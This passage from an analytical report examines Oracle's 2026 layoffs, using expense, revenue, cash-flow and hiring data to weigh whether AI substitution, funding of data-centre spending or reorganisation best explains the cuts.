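The last row is the fairest measure of the four, though its headcount still includes the people who run the infrastructure business. More than half of the 11% increase comes from employing fewer people, and the rest comes from revenue growth of about 4% outside infrastructure. Exchange rates lifted that revenue growth. Software support revenue, for example, grew by 1% in dollars but would have shrunk by 1% at constant exchange rates.

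AI tools could produce an 11% gain in revenue per employee, but any large layoff raises this figure at first, because revenue from existing contracts continues while the number of employees falls. The gain is therefore not evidence for any one of the three explanations over the others.

### The first quarter after the cuts

The quarter from June to August 2026 allows a cleaner comparison because most of the people Oracle laid off in the spring had left the payroll by then, whereas a year earlier the cuts had barely begun. The expenses below come from the results Oracle published on 10 September. The last column shows the quarter's saving multiplied by four and divided by the number of jobs lost in fiscal 2026.

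| Department | Jobs lost in fiscal 2026 | Change in quarterly expense | Yearly saving per lost job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | 6,000 (19%) | −$252 million (−12%) | $168,000 |
| Services | 3,000 (8%) | −$47 million (−4%) | $63,000 |
| Research and development | 7,000 (14%) | −$90 million (−4%) | $51,000 |

The figures per job are rough, especially for services, because Oracle rounds its headcounts to the nearest thousand. But the gap between sales and research is too large for rounding to explain. Oracle saved about as much per sales job as one would expect a salesperson to cost, but its savings per job in research and development were less than a quarter of the department's average expense per person.

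The location of the jobs may explain part of the missing saving, since an engineer in India usually costs much less than one in California. Oracle may also have spent the money on pay rises, new specialists, computers or AI tools. The results don't show how much each of these contributed.

Research and development is the department where Oracle said AI had allowed smaller teams, and the cuts there freed the least money per job. This counts against the explanation that Oracle cut those 7,000 jobs to free up money. It is consistent with AI replacing workers, if AI tools and the people who use them well are expensive, and with a reorganisation in which Oracle exchanged one set of skills for another.

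Oracle cut its sales costs substantially, but its executives never claimed that AI was doing salespeople's work. Either the need to save money or the decline of the licence business explains those cuts better than AI does.

Revenue outside cloud infrastructure grew by about 3% on the year, slightly less than in fiscal 2026. Oracle reported that cloud applications revenue grew by 10%, compared with 11% for all of the previous year. Licence revenue fell by 15%, but its quarterly changes in fiscal 2026 ranged from a 21% fall to a 2% rise, so there is no clear change after the cuts.

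The only hint of a change is in services revenue, which fell 7% from $1,523 million in March to May 2026 to $1,414 million in June to August. It was almost flat between the same two quarters in 2025. Year-over-year growth slowed to 5%, from the 13% Oracle reported for March to May.

With fewer consultants, Oracle may have turned down or delayed some projects, which would fit the funding explanation. But if AI has shortened installations as much as Sicilia claims, customers may also be paying for fewer hours. A single quarter's result can also depend on when a few large projects end, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

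Oracle announced two new products with its September results: a tool that maps a company's data for AI to use, and a hospital records system made up of AI agents. Their launch suggests that development had not stalled after Oracle lost a seventh of its research staff, but the announcement doesn't show that the records system works in hospitals. Soon afterwards, Magouyrk told employees that faster coding wasn't reaching customers quickly enough.

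### The layoffs of September 2026

On Friday 11 September, Oracle raised the expected cost of its 2026 Restructuring Plan by another $700 million, to about $2.8 billion. It told investors that the increase covered "additional actions that we expect to take" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day*). On Monday 14 September, employees received emails telling them that it was their last working day.

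In August, before the layoffs, Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs* cited a report that some teams would shrink by double-digit percentages.

Oracle did not say how many jobs it would cut in the new round. IANS's *Oracle begins fresh layoff round as AI infrastructure spending soars* (2026) mentions unconfirmed estimates of 7,000 to 10,000. Each job cut in fiscal 2026 cost an average of $86,000. At that rate, the extra $700 million would cover about 8,100 cuts, and the money left from the earlier budget could bring the total to about 10,500.

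The two calculations agree well, but the estimates may be based on the same budget. A week later, Oracle listed "130,000+" employees on its website, which would also fit a cut of that size.

In the emails, Oracle gave much the same reason as in those of 31 March, "current business needs", according to Открытые системы's *Oracle закладывает дальнейший рост расходов на реструктуризацию* (2026). Oracle again told investors that part of the plan was linked to bringing AI into some functions, according to 金融界's *一边加码AI投入一边努力控费！甲骨文(ORCL.US)2026财年重组成本再增7亿美元* (2026). Oracle gave the same reason in its annual report and may simply have reused the wording, so the statement adds little support for the idea that AI replaced workers.

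Millward (2026), in *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success*, reviewed dozens of LinkedIn posts by people who said they had lost their jobs. Their units included NetSuite, the former Cerner and Oracle Cloud Infrastructure. One person had worked on returning faulty AI chips to service for Oracle's partners.

Infrastructure revenue had just grown by 121% in a year, so a reorganisation confined to weak units can't explain cuts there. But people who post on LinkedIn are not a representative sample, and even a fast-growing division can close an unwanted team.

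Two people on Millward's list had used AI in their work. A support engineer with twelve years at Oracle had analysed logs with ChatGPT, Claude and other models, and a security engineer had used OpenAI's coding tool for automation. These cases show that AI was helping with real work at Oracle, which it must do before it can replace workers. They also show that some people who could use the tools still lost their jobs, so a lack of AI skills can't be the whole reason for the cuts.

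The September round looks less like Oracle's usual restructurings than the March one did. Under the 2024 plan, Oracle had replaced most of the people who left. In September, it enlarged a plan named after the previous fiscal year and resumed cutting jobs before its headcount had recovered at all.

### Whether the cuts follow the spending

If Oracle cut jobs to pay for data centres, its restructuring expense should rise when spending does. Quarter by quarter, it didn't.

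| Quarter | Capital expenditure, $ billion | Free cash flow, $ billion | Restructuring expense, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2025 | 8.5 | −0.4 | 415 |
| September–November 2025 | 12.0 | −10.0 | 411 |
| December 2025–February 2026 | 18.6 | −11.5 | 156 |
| March–May 2026 | 16.5 | −1.9 | 822 |
| June–August 2026 | 28.5 | −5.4 | 94 |

(The last restructuring figure includes a few other items.)

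The largest expense came in the only quarter when capital spending fell, and the smallest came in the quarter when capital spending was highest. This rules out a simple version of the funding explanation, in which managers cut jobs whenever a large bill arrives. But layoffs take months to plan, and managers would consider future bills as well as those already paid.

The timing of Oracle's additions to the plan fits that view better. Oracle added $489 million in March, after its worst quarter for free cash flow, and $700 million in September, after its highest quarter of capital spending. But capital spending rose in three of the four quarters after the first, so almost any decision Oracle made would have followed an increase.

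Oracle also needed cash less urgently in September than in March. It had sold $20 billion of ordinary shares over the summer, and AI customers had paid it $11.4 billion in advance. Free cash flow was about $4 billion better than analysts had expected, according to 金融界. If an urgent need for cash had been the only reason for the cuts, Oracle could have paused them.

Without the advance payments, free cash flow would have been minus $16.8 billion. Oracle still had at least half a year of heavier spending ahead, and its credit rating had dropped to one step above junk in July. Its position is better described as a continuing effort to hold down costs than as a cash crisis.

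Profit margins support that version of the funding explanation. Oracle's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock awards and restructuring, was 42% in June to August, the same as a year earlier, even though the expenses of running its cloud and software business had risen by 77%.

If Oracle had spent as much as a year earlier on sales, services, research and administration, its adjusted margin would have been about 40%, the minimum it told investors in October that it would maintain in fiscal 2030. Lower staff costs would have helped the margin whatever the motive for the cuts, but they give Oracle a good financial reason to keep cutting after the immediate need for cash has eased.

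### Hiring and outside contractors

Oracle was still hiring for AI and data-centre roles while it laid people off, as Hale (2026) noted in September in *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring*. This fits the reorganisation explanation, which predicts hiring in stronger units. It fits the funding explanation almost as well, because Oracle earns nothing from a data centre until it has people to run it. It is also consistent with substitution, since a company can automate database maintenance and still need electricians.

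Oracle is hiring, but it doesn't publish how many people it hires. It normally reports its headcount once a year, so the next official figure is due in June 2027. The open posts on its careers website are not a reliable count, because companies leave old advertisements up and sometimes use a single one to fill several jobs. Oracle also hasn't said whether it has rehired any of the people it dismissed. Rehiring them would be some of the clearest evidence that it cut too far.

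American visa records have similar limits. Before sponsoring someone for an H-1B visa, an employer must file an application with the Department of Labor, which publishes the data. One application can cover several workers, and many are for people the company already employs. A high number of applications from Oracle would therefore show that it still wanted foreign specialists, but not that it had replaced anyone it laid off.

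Rhos Dyke, whose company Acropolis Advisors helps customers install and use Oracle's software, told Millward that the layoffs could send more work to such partners. This was a forecast, and he would benefit if it came true. He also thought the cuts might mean that AI was replacing some of Oracle's own engineering work, so he saw both as possible at once.

If Oracle had handed much of its consulting to partners, its services revenue should have fallen. That revenue did drop between spring and summer, which is compatible with a small shift, but it was still higher than a year earlier. The quarterly results don't separate contractors from employees, so the only official figure is still the $37 million increase in fiscal 2026, which gives the funding explanation very little support.

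### Support and reliability

Evidence that customer service had worsened would most strengthen the funding explanation. Oracle has not published figures comparing support response times or the number of open cases before and after the cuts.

The September cuts included some people whose absence customers might notice. The support engineer who used AI to read logs had handled the most difficult cases, including some for US Defense Department applications. Millward's list also includes a reliability engineer with five years at Oracle and a customer success executive with 26. Losing them could make support worse, but it isn't evidence that support has deteriorated, particularly if colleagues with AI tools can take over their cases.

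Outages are an even less reliable measure. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 AI chips to customers between the end of May and its September results, and added 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity in the quarter. A company growing that fast will probably have more breakdowns even if it lays nobody off. Blaming a particular outage on the layoffs requires knowing what caused it and whether a laid-off employee would have prevented or shortened it.

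Oracle's revenue does not yet show clearly how customers have responded to the cuts. Software support revenue was 1% lower in June to August than a year earlier, after being flat in the previous quarter. Oracle attributes the decline in its software business to customers moving to the cloud, which is plausible given the steady growth of its cloud applications. Many of the contracts that produced this revenue date from before the March layoffs, so customers who are unhappy with the service may not have had a chance to leave.
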